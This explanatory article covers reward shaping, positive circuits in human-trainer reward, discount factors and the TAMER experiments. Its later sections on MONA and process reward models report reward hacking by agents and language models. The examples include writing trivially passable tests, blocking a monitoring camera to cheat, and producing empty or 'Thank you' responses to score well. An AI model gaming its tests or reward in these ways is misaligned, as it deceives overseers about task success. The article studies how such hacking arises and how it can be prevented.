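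The usual remedy is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that an agent can converge to a different solution if the designer doesn't do this. Some episodes also end at a time limit, when the agent may be in any state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a potential that keeps its ordinary values until the last step of the episode, where it is zero in every state.

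### What necessity does and does not imply

Suppose two routes lead from the same start to the same end in the same number of steps, and the extra rewards add up to 1 more on the upper route. No potential could produce this difference, because the potential-based total depends only on the ends and the length. If the task reward makes the lower route better by 0.5, an agent trained on the sum of the two rewards takes the upper route, even though the lower one is better for the task. For any extra reward that isn't potential-based, one can build a task in which the agent chooses wrongly, by making the task reward higher for the other option by half the discrepancy.

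But if the task reward favours the lower route by 2, the same extra reward does no harm. The necessity half of the theorem is about guarantees across all tasks, so a reward that isn't potential-based may still be harmless, or even useful, in a particular task. Ng and colleagues write that such rewards "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP.

Knowing something about the environment may not widen the choice of rewards guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The original proof that only potential-based rewards have this guarantee allows any state to follow any other, as if a robot could jump from the kitchen to the attic. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, rule out such jumps and find that, for γ below 1, the result still holds. Their proof requires only that, whenever two different states could come next, the agent might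 have an action that leads to each. Knowing that the environment is a grid, but not where its walls are, is therefore not enough to allow other rewards.

### Bicycles, soccer robots and the loop-sum test

The word "potential" comes from physics. A hiker who walks a circular route gains no height overall. Similarly, if γ = 1, potential-based rewards add up to zero along any path that returns to its starting state. If the extra rewards along such a path don't add up to zero, no potential function can have produced them.

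With γ below 1, the discounted sum of potential-based rewards around a loop need not be zero, but it must be the same for all loops of equal length from the same state. Jenner and colleagues prove more generally that a reward is the difference of a bounded potential exactly when all endless paths from a given state have the same return. Individual steps in a loop may still earn positive reward, but, as Bahrpeyma notes, the agent cannot raise its return by looping.

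The best-known failure of the test involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to ride to a goal by rewarding it for driving towards the goal, but they did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

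Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of four states in which reaching the goal earns 100 and any other move earns −1. The designer adds 3 for each move forward. A step forward and back then earns 2 − 1 = +1, so with γ = 1 an agent that repeats it often enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this by making the extra reward the difference of a potential that rises by 3 from one state to the next. A step forward and back then earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

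A robot can fail at soccer for the same reason. The robot is rewarded for scoring goals, but goals are rare, so a designer adds a bonus for getting the ball. If there is no penalty for losing the ball, the robot can earn more reward by touching it repeatedly than by shooting. With a potential that is higher when the robot has the ball, the robot would lose the bonus each time it lost possession. In their abstract, Ng and colleagues trace "some well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

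### How a trainer's signals fail the test

The designers of these rewards could have checked their formulas for loops that let an agent collect reward repeatedly. A trainer who gives rewards by pressing keys has no formula to check. To satisfy the theorem, the trainer would have to subtract exactly as much reward each time the agent retreats as they gave when it advanced.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, apply the theorem to human feedback. They argue that people respond infrequently and sometimes contradict the optimal policy, which violates the condition that an extra reward must be potential-based. They are right about real trainers, but gaps and mistakes do not by themselves break the condition. Suppose a trainer means to give potential-based signals, responds to a random tenth of the moves, and presses the wrong key one time in five. The average signal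 for each transition is then 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06 times the intended one. A potential multiplied by 0.06 is still a potential, so an agent that averages over enough signals keeps the guarantee, though it learns more slowly.

The guarantee fails when the gaps in feedback follow a pattern. A corridor trainer might mean to give +1 for each move to the right and −1 for each move to the left, but overlook half of the moves to the left. The average rewards are then +1 and −0.5, as in the corridor table, so a step right and back left earns +0.5 on average. The kitchen trainers, who praised far more than they punished, may have produced the same kind of surplus, whether they overlooked mistakes or chose to forgive them.

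Trainers create another kind of surplus when their standards change. Suppose a trainer gives +1 when the agent first enters cell 3, then gets used to seeing it there and takes back only 0.5 when it leaves. The agent gains 0.5 for ending up where it started. A potential can safely change during training, as Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012, but only if the value credited when the agent enters a state equals the value deducted when it leaves. Trainers don't track these values, so the two may not match.

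Human reward may also depend on what the agent did earlier. In the virtual dog experiment with the detour, people tended to reward a step after two bad walks and to punish the same step after two better ones. A function that assigns one number to each grid position cannot produce both responses. One could define the dog's state to include its whole history, and *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for such states. The extra reward must then be the difference in potential between one history and the next, so a trainer's signals may depend on the past but must still cancel in the same way.

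The designer must also decide how large a reward each key press represents. Griffith and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for a method that adds feedback to the task reward. The best value was 100 in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 in a small version of Frogger. The scale can affect only how quickly the agent learns if the rewards are potential-based, but otherwise it can also change which policy is optimal, because a surplus too small to outweigh the task reward at one scale may outweigh it at another.

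### When human reward replaces the task reward

When the trainer's signals are the agent's only reward, there is no original optimal policy for the theorem to preserve. Bahrpeyma allows one exception, when an explicit construction relates the new reward to the original task.

Potential-based signals are safe to add to a task reward, but they are useless as the only reward if the agent maximises its return with the same γ. Suppose the corridor trainer gives +1 for each move to the right and −1 for each move to the left, and the agent receives no other reward. With γ = 1, the direct route from cell 1 to cell 4 earns +3. A route with a hundred detours also earns +3, because the rewards along each detour sum to zero. The agent has no reason to prefer the direct route.

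Any guarantee of an optimal policy must come from an assumption about how the trainer's signals relate to the task. The designer might assume that the signals approximate advantages, or that they mark each action as right or wrong. The guarantee depends on how well the assumption holds, and the evidence on real trainers doesn't fully support any of the simple assumptions.

### The corridor signal taken apart

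To see how much of the corridor trainer's signal is useful, suppose the task she has in mind gives a reward of −1 per move, so the best policy is the shortest route. With γ = 1, the best possible returns from cells 1, 2 and 3 are −3, −2 and −1. Moving right from cell 2 gives −1 and leads to cell 3, which is worth −1. The total of −2 equals the value of cell 2, so the optimal advantage, meaning the advantage measured against the best policy, is 0. Moving left gives −1 and leads to cell 1, which is worth −3, for a total of −4 and an optimal advantage of −2. The optimal advantages of moving right and left are the same in cell 3.

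| Move | Trainer's signal | Change in minus the distance to the goal | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Left | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Right, then left | +0.5 | 0 | −2 |

The trainer's signal fits a simple formula:

signal = 0.75 × optimal advantage + 1

Adding the constant 1 to the advantage gives a reward of 0 + 1 = +1 for moving right and −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 for moving left. The advantages rank the two moves correctly, and on their own they give a step right and back left a total of −1.5. The constant adds 1 for each move, which raises the total to +0.5 and makes the loop rewarding.

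An agent that has only these signals and maximises its return at γ = 1 should never enter cell 4. Going straight there from cell 2 earns +2 and ends the episode, while each round trip between cells 2 and 3 adds 0.5. The trainer still judged every move correctly. If she had given 0.3 less for every move, her signals would have been +0.7 and −0.8, a round trip would have lost 0.1, and the direct route would have been optimal.

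If the designer instead adds the original signals to a task reward of −1 per move, the agent receives 0 for right and −1.5 for left, and the direct route is optimal. The signals still fail the loop-sum test, but they do no harm in this task. If the penalty were only 0.2 per move, the agent would receive +0.8 for right and −0.7 for left, and it could again gain reward by looping. The loop yields a net gain whenever the penalty is below 0.25 per move.

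In a continuing task with γ below 1, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the optimal policy does not change. The constant is potential-based, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This potential is not available in an episodic task, where Φ must be zero at the end. A positive constant then adds reward for each step the episode lasts, and a negative one subtracts it. A trainer's generosity is therefore a particular problem in tasks where reaching the goal ends the episode.

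### Safe rewards for a known task

Without the constant, the corridor trainer's signals would be proportional to the optimal advantage, which would be a safe reward in almost any task. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others. An agent that always chooses best actions therefore earns a total of 0, and one that ever chooses another action earns less. This is true whatever discount factor the learning agent uses, because discounting a negative number never makes it positive.

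The one exception is a task with γ = 1 and no penalty for delay. In such a task, an action that puts off reaching the goal also has an optimal advantage of 0, so an agent could keep choosing such actions and never reach the goal. The penalty of 1 per move rules this out in the corridor.

In potential-based shaping, the average shaped reward for an action equals its optimal advantage if the designer sets Φ to the best possible return from each state. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) notes that the optimal value of every state is then zero, so the agent has only the non-zero action values left to learn. The theorem by itself covers only agents that learn with the task's discount factor, but the argument from signs also covers agents that learn with a different one.

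The argument doesn't depend on the size of the negative rewards either. A trainer who gave no feedback after every best action and some punishment, however small, after every other action would be giving a safe reward. But real trainers tend to keep praising good behaviour long after the agent has learned it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards that are safe in this sense. Ng and colleagues required a reward to be safe in every environment. Skalse and colleagues fix the environment and the discount factor, and ask which rewards have the same optimal policies as the task reward there. A new reward R₂ qualifies if some function Ψ, with one number per state, satisfies this condition for every state and action:

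E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

The two sides must be equal for exactly the actions that are optimal in the original task. Ψ is the best possible return under the new reward. Setting Ψ to zero everywhere gives the silent trainer, whose reward is zero for the optimal actions and negative for the rest.

This class is much wider than potential-based shaping. It includes multiplying all rewards by a positive number and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. A trainer can therefore praise lucky results and scold unlucky ones without changing which policy is optimal, as long as the praise and scolding balance out on average for each action.

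For some agents, fewer changes to the reward leave behaviour the same. Skalse and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its optimal advantage, so better actions are more likely. This agent's behaviour stays the same only under potential-based shaping and shifts of reward between outcomes. Doubling every reward would make it choose the best actions more often.

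To check the condition, a designer has to know which actions are optimal in every state, and someone who knew that would have little need to train an agent. The trainer may know the optimal actions, at least in the states the agent visits, but must also give signals that satisfy the inequality. The corridor trainer recognises the right move every time, but with γ = 1 her signals still make going back and forth more rewarding than reaching the goal.

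## Choosing how far ahead the agent looks

The designer can't control how the corridor trainer gives rewards, but can choose a discount factor γ below 1. If γ is low enough, the same rewards lead the agent straight to the goal.

### The corridor at five discount factors

Suppose the agent is in cell 3. Moving right earns +1 and ends the episode, so finishing has a return of 1 whatever γ is. The agent could instead step left for −0.5, step right for +1, and keep repeating this. Each round trip takes two steps, so each one counts γ² times as much as the one before. The return from looping forever is

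(γ − 0.5) + γ²(γ − 0.5) + γ⁴(γ − 0.5) + … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

| γ | Return from finishing | Return from looping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | finish |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 | finish |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | loop |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 | loop |
| 1 | 1 | grows without limit | loop |

The two returns are equal when γ² + γ = 1.5, so looping has the higher return once γ exceeds about 0.82. The loop is a positive circuit at every γ, because its rewards add up to +0.5, but only an agent that gives enough weight to later rewards will prefer it. In this corridor, an agent with Cobot's discount factor of 0.7 or the kitchen robot's 0.75 would not loop, but one with the values of 0.9 and above that programmers usually choose would.

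The trainer could try to solve the problem by giving more reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, the reward for the last move would have to be more than 24.6, or about 25 presses of the reward key, but at γ = 1, no number of presses would be enough.

The threshold also depends on how strict the trainer is. If she gave −0.9 for each move to the left, looping would have the higher return only when γ was above about 0.97, and if she gave −1 or less, it never would. A designer who doesn't know how strict the trainer will be can't work out which discount factors are safe.

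### Steep discounting in earlier systems

Knox and Stone noticed that all earlier systems that learned from human reward discounted the future more steeply than is usual in reinforcement learning. The designers had used γ = 0.75 and γ = 0.9 for tasks that end at a goal, and values from 0.7 to 0.99 for continuing tasks. TAMER, Knox and Stone's own method, uses γ = 0.

The value of 0.99 is less of an exception than it looks, because it comes from a controller for a prosthetic limb with time steps of only 5 milliseconds. A reward one second ahead is 200 steps away and counts only about 13 per cent as much as an immediate one. If each step lasted 0.8 seconds, as in the grid world described below, the same reward would keep about 99 per cent of its weight. Discount factors from two systems are therefore comparable only if their steps are about the same length.

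Nobody had identified this trend before or explained why low values worked. Knox had described the likely reason, the "positive circuits" problem, in his 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*. People tend to give more positive than negative reward, so some loop in the task is likely to have a positive total reward. Knox and Stone tested this explanation in six experiments in their 2014 article.

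### Nineteen trainers' rewards in Mountain Car

In the first experiment, Knox and Stone reused the records of the nineteen people who had trained Mountain Car agents in 2009. They used each person's key presses to fit a reward model, a function that predicts the human reward for any state and action. They kept each model fixed and had new agents learn from it for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

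Average performance was best at low discount factors (γ) and got worse as γ rose. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, meaning the car never reached the top in the last 500 episodes. At γ = 1, all 19 did.

The failing agents were good at collecting reward. With every model, the agent earned more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the γ = 1 agents for five of the models, and each kept driving roughly the same circuit. Many γ = 1 agents performed well early in learning before their performance quickly fell to the minimum, so a designer who stopped training early could have mistaken a bad objective for a good one.

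Because the reward models were kept fixed, γ alone explains the difference in behaviour. But the trainers had been teaching myopic agents, and someone teaching a far-sighted agent might notice it looping and change how they reward it.

### Live training with VI-TAMER

To test whether trainers adapt, Knox and Stone needed people to train far-sighted agents live. They also needed an agent that quickly found nearly the best policy for whatever rewards it had received. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a failure was due to slow learning or to the choice of γ.

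Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, runs two processes at the same time. One updates a reward model R̂ from the trainer's key presses. The other is value iteration, a standard planning method that keeps a number V(s) for each state, its estimate of the best possible return from there. It repeatedly sweeps through all the states and updates each estimate:

V(s) ← maxₐ [R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the brackets. The algorithm requires T in advance, so the agent has only the trainer's rewards to learn.

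The corridor shows how planning further ahead leads to looping. Suppose γ = 0.99, the reward model is exactly right, all value estimates start at 0, and each sweep updates all the cells together. After the first sweep, every cell has a value of 1, the best immediate reward. In the second sweep, turning back from cell 3 is worth −0.5 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.49, less than the 1 for finishing. But this sweep also raises the value of cell 2 to 1.99, so in the third sweep turning back is worth −0.5 + 0.99 × 1.99 = 1.47, and from then on the agent prefers it to finishing.

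The experiment used a 30-cell maze in which the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Online workers had to teach a simulated robot frog to find water as fast as possible. Each move lasted about 0.8 seconds, and VI-TAMER swept through all 30 cells about 40 times per move. Training ended when the frog had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1). After they excluded unusable sessions, 42 trainers remained, with seven to ten in each group.

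The higher γ was, the fewer agents reached the goal. The difference in full success from γ = 0 was statistically significant at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, but not at γ = 0.7. Within each group, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any agent that did.

Trainers adapted to γ. At γ = 0, all of them gave more positive than negative reward, but at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most gave more negative than positive. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

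Despite adapting, most trainers left at least one positive circuit in their reward model (35 of 42, or 83.3 per cent). The article's preview of its results gives 86.6 per cent, which no whole number out of 42 would produce. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still left a positive circuit, because a trainer can be strict overall but lenient in one part of the maze. The count includes the models from the γ = 0 group, in which a positive circuit does no harm.

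### Sending the agent back to the start

In an episodic task, an agent that reaches the goal loses all the praise it could have collected by staying. Knox and Stone removed this loss by turning the task into a continuing one. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the starting state and can go on collecting reward.

In the corridor, moving right from cell 3 now leads to cell 1. An agent that always moves right earns +1 at every step, so at γ = 0.99 its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Looping between cells 2 and 3, starting from cell 3, still returns 24.6. Because +1 is the largest reward available, always moving right is optimal for every γ below 1, although the trainer has not changed how she gives rewards.

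Knox and Stone point out that the conversion is equivalent to keeping the task episodic and giving the final state a value equal to the discounted return from the start. In the corridor, the move into cell 4 would then be worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 instead of 1, well above the 24.6 needed to make finishing worthwhile.

They repeated the maze experiment with this change and had 107 usable sessions, 20 to 23 for each discount factor. Success no longer depended noticeably on γ, as long as γ was below 1. The γ = 0.99 group did best, with 19 of 23 agents reaching the goal five times within 300 moves. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent with live human reward. At γ = 0.9 and below, agents that received a higher proportion of positive reward now tended to do better, as one would expect.

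At γ = 1, only 12 of 23 agents succeeded. Without discounting, any policy with a positive average reward has an infinite return in a continuing task, so the return can't be used to tell a good policy from a mediocre one.

The conversion works because, with γ close to 1, an agent in a continuing task roughly maximises its average reward per step, so it prefers a loop only if the loop yields more reward per step than the route to the goal. A loop can still yield more. Suppose the corridor trainer presses the reward key six times when the agent enters cell 3 from cell 2. The full route then earns 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 in three steps, or 2.67 per step, while looping between cells 2 and 3 earns 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 in two steps, or 2.75 per step. At γ = 0.99, the agent again does better by looping.

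The conversion doesn't help with state training either. If a trainer praises a dog equally for every step onto the path, the dog in a continuing task still gets as much praise by pacing as by walking to the house.

### Whether far-sighted agents learned the goal

If agents did equally well at all discount factors below 1, a designer might as well choose γ = 0, which is much simpler to implement. The argument for a higher γ is that a far-sighted agent might learn the trainer's goal as well as which moves she approves of. Suppose the corridor trainer gave +1 for entering cell 4 and nothing for any other move. At γ = 0.99, moving right in cell 2 would be worth 0.99, and the agent could work out the whole route. At γ = 0, the agent would prefer to move right in cell 3 but have no preference in cell 2.

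People's rewards may not convey a goal, though. A trainer who gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one describes only a policy. Knox and Stone therefore tested what the successful agents from the continuing experiment had learned beyond the route.

In the first test, each agent started from ten cells away from the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful agents reached the goal within 100 moves from all ten cells. Agents trained with lower discount factors did this less often. But some groups may have explored these cells more than others during training, which could explain part of the difference.

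In the second test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route two cells before the goal, so the agent had to find a detour that its trainer had never shown it. They set the predicted reward for moving into the blocked cell to zero. At γ = 0.99, 9 of the 19 successful agents still reached the goal. Only 1 of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 12 at γ = 1. None of the agents trained at γ = 0 or γ = 0.7 reached it.

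The blocked route is the harder test, because an agent that has only memorised approved moves cannot get round the obstacle. About half of the γ = 0.99 agents had learned enough about the goal to find another way, while the rest had not, although they had done just as well in the original maze. A high discount factor lets an agent use information about the goal, but the trainer still has to supply that information through her rewards.

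### When planning covers only nearby states

VI-TAMER can update all 30 cells 40 times per move, but most real tasks have far too many states for this. Common learning algorithms mainly update the states near the agent. Knox and Stone built a second version, aVI-TAMER, that plans by simulating 40-step paths from the agent's current position, using the kind of tree search found in Go programs. It therefore updates nearby states often and distant ones rarely or never.

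In the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, this version did much worse than VI-TAMER. It took a median of 250 moves to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER, and significantly fewer agents reached the goal ten times. It made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the gap, since even 16 times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than two moves.

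They suspect the trainers' generosity is again the cause. All value estimates start at 0, and most rewards are positive, so a state's value tends to rise each time the algorithm updates it. Familiar states therefore look better than unfamiliar ones, and the agent stays near them, which leads to more updates there. Because the agent never gets near the goal, the trainer cannot reward it for doing so.

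One possible remedy is to start with high estimates for every state, so that unfamiliar ones look attractive. But the agent would then explore widely and frustrate its trainer by appearing to ignore them. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the trainer's average reward instead, but they did not test this.

Making the maze task continuing did not significantly improve aVI-TAMER's overall success, but there was weak evidence that it made good behaviour last longer. Among agents that completed the shortest route early on, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one.

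A continuing version of the Mountain Car experiment gave a more favourable result. Its learning algorithm also concentrates on nearby states, but the reward models came from trainers whose agents had already reached the top, so the models included rewards near the goal. The continuing version did better than the episodic one at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 the car needed 153 fewer steps per episode on average. Its performance still declined as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

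### A pit closer than the goal

In the episodic maze, trainers could avoid positive circuits by only punishing the agent. If every move gets a reward of −1, the agent's best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. That means taking the shortest route to the goal, provided that reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. If there were a pit one step to the left of cell 1 in the corridor, an agent starting in cell 1 would jump into it, because that gives a total reward of −1 and walking to cell 4 gives almost −3.

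Knox and Stone added such a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was, to represent tasks like driving, where crashing takes less time than reaching the destination. They tested both algorithms in episodic and continuing versions at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 usable sessions for each combination. VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best. They describe its advantage as significant in five of six comparisons, though one of the five has a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

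In the episodic version, the weaker planner did better than VI-TAMER, and significantly more of its agents reached the goal ten times. Knox and Stone suggest that it did better because it was worse at finding positive circuits and so less likely to get caught in them. They write that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". Similarly, people in the virtual dog experiments found it harder to train agents that were better at maximising reward.

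### Myopic or far-sighted

A designer who chooses γ also chooses how to interpret the trainer's signals. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. This is correct if the signals are action values, advantages or labels, because each of these ranks the actions in a state without adding later signals. With a high γ, the agent treats the signals as rewards to add up, the interpretation that fits trainers' behaviour worst.

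Adding up signals that already take the future into account is not always harmful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a designer who assumes people compare two pieces of behaviour by total reward, when they actually compare how far each falls short of the best possible. The function the designer learns as a reward is then really the optimal advantage. If it is exact, it creates no positive circuit, unlike the corridor trainer's signals, which include a positive constant.

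A drawback of myopia is the extra work for the trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, write that the trainer of a myopic agent must micromanage its behaviour, whereas algorithms that seek long-term reward are harder to design but, when they work, easier on the trainer. A myopic agent's trainer has to give useful feedback in every kind of situation the agent will meet, and teach it again when a change in the environment makes the old route useless.

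| | Myopic (γ = 0) | Far-sighted (γ near 1, below 1) |
|---|---|---|
| What the trainer must teach | the right action in each kind of situation | the goal can be enough |
| Positive circuits | no effect | a serious danger in episodic tasks, less so in continuing ones |
| A blocked route | the trainer must teach a new one | the agent may find one itself |
| What the agent needs | predictions of the trainer's signals | these predictions and a way to plan or estimate returns |

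If a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, Knox and Stone recommended that the agent either learn myopically or treat the task as continuing. For practical applications in 2014, they advised myopic learning because real tasks were usually too large to plan through completely. They expected far-sighted agents in continuing tasks to eventually bring the greatest advances.

The evidence for this advice comes from two small tasks, only one of which was used in the live experiments. There is strong evidence that a high γ is dangerous in episodic tasks, since both tasks showed the problem clearly and positive circuits explain it. The evidence for the benefits of far-sightedness is weaker because it comes mainly from nine agents that found a way around one obstacle.

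### Myopic optimisation of language models

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed myopic learning for a different reason. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and a human overseer might not notice the connection. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to maximise the sum of two immediate quantities:

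r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the ordinary reward for the action. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. There is no term for later rewards, so γ = 0. The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA was scored the same way at each step and earned less reward, but it wrote better code.

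Another test, Camera Dropbox, resembles the corridor more closely. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent planned by changing the number of value-iteration steps. With accurate approval, the myopic agent did the task as intended, while agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. Similarly, the corridor agent finishes after two sweeps and turns back after three.

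When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. In the original MONA results, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs, and agents trained with MONA and ideal approval cheated in none. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the ideal approval with a learned model of it in small pilot runs. The best of these showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with ideal approval.

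MONA, like interactive shaping at γ = 0, leaves foresight to the person giving feedback. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research on human reward for this idea, including the finding that human feedback often contains foresight. However, the two methods guard against different errors. The corridor trainer sees everything and judges each move correctly, and the error comes from adding up her signals. In Camera Dropbox, the agent corrupts the means of judging it, so the reward is wrong.

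MONA also requires that the overseer's approval not depend on what actually happens after the action, a condition that a live trainer would probably break. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the multi-step hacking came back. A trainer with a reward key usually reacts after seeing what an action led to, and may well reward a lucky or deceptive result. Setting γ to 0 therefore protects against positive circuits in interactive shaping but does not provide all of MONA's protection against deception.

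Neither method prevents hacks that take only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both for these reasons and because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

### Adding up scores for steps of reasoning

A closer parallel to positive circuits has appeared in training language models to solve mathematical problems. A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a written solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on a dataset in which people had judged whether individual steps were correct. When the sum of its scores was used as the return, the language model's training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the language model's average result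 on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent.

With summed scores, the model had learned to write only steps in which it thought about the problem, because those scored well and attempts to solve it risked a low score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the general problem compensation, in which a few high-scoring steps can make up for incorrect ones. Praise for moving right makes up for punishment in the corridor in the same way.

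Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is only as good as its worst step:

value of a solution = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

This rule would also stop the corridor agent from looping. The direct route has a minimum reward of +1, while any route with a step to the left has a minimum of −0.5, however much praise the agent collects. The language model's average result rose to 49.3 per cent with the minimum, and to 53.3 per cent when the researchers also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems.

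The minimum also has a weakness, because it includes no reward for finishing. If the corridor agent could stop at any time, stopping after one move to the right would score as well as reaching cell 4. In the experiment without rewards for correct answers, the model began at around update 270 to produce empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you", and the process reward model gave these high scores. The gains therefore came from earlier updates.

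Averaging the scores doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models rewarded partly for the average score of their steps split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the proportion of correct steps. Under a rule that divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step. The continuing corridor has a related problem when a loop gives more reward per move than the route to the goal.

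Some language models do repeat themselves. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that with two existing kinds of step-scoring model, reward rose quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. The Mountain Car agents also collected more reward as they got worse at the task. But summed scores don't always cause the repetition. In a separate experiment by Cheng and colleagues that used the minimum score instead of the sum, training collapsed within five updates after an automatic checker had accepted long, repetitive answers as correct.

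The parallel has limits. A language model's state includes all the text it has written so far, so it never returns to an earlier state, and repeated sentences aren't strictly a positive circuit. Its responses also have a maximum length, so the sum of its scores stays finite even without discounting. And the step scores come from a fixed network, which keeps giving "Thank you" a high score throughout training. A live trainer can see that the agent has stopped making progress and change her signals, although most trainers in the episodic maze still left a positive circuit in place.

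## Learning a model of the trainer's reward

A myopic agent acts before the trainer reacts, so it must predict how she will react to each option. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the method with γ = 0 that Knox and Stone proposed in 2009, uses the trainer's key presses to learn these predictions.

Knox and Stone assume that the trainer's rewards follow some function H(s, a), which gives her reward for action a in state s. The agent fits an estimate of this function, Ĥ, to the signals it has received, and takes the action with the highest prediction:

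a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

Training the agent is then a supervised learning problem, which means fitting a function to examples of inputs and outputs. The inputs are states and actions, and the outputs are the trainer's signals. The main complication is that the signals arrive late.

### Dividing one key press among several actions

TAMER assumes that each signal is meant for a single action, but it doesn't try to identify that action with certainty. It gives every recent action a share of the credit, equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. The designer supplies a probability density f for the trainer's reaction time. If an action began t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₂ seconds before it, its credit is

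c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₂ to t₁

The credits of all the recent actions add up to 1.

In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds from action to reward was equally likely. Suppose each action lasts 0.15 seconds and the trainer presses the reward key 0.1 seconds after the latest action began. An action's credit is the time it spent inside the 0.4-second window that ends 0.2 seconds before the key press, divided by 0.4.

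| Action | Seconds before the key press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left (latest) | 0.10 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push left | 0.25 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Push right | 0.40 to 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Push right | 0.55 to 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Push left (earliest) | 0.70 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The agent then updates its model. Knox and Stone used a linear model, which describes each state and action by a list of numbers called features, φ, and predicts the reward as their weighted sum, w·φ. For a signal of size h, the agent averages the features of the recent actions, using the credits as weights, and adjusts w in proportion to the error:

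φ̄ = Σ cᵢφᵢ
error = h − w·φ̄
w ← w + α × error × φ̄

The step size α controls how much the model changes after each signal. Suppose the model has one weight for pushing right and one for pushing left, both starting at 0. The two pushes to the right together get 0.75 of the credit, and the pushes to the left get 0.25. The model predicts 0, so a key press of +1 gives an error of 1. With α = 0.2, the weight for right rises to 0.15 and the weight for left to 0.05. Left got a little credit it didn't deserve, but the agent now prefers right. The features in the experiment also encoded the car's position and speed, so a signal mostly affected predictions for similar situations.

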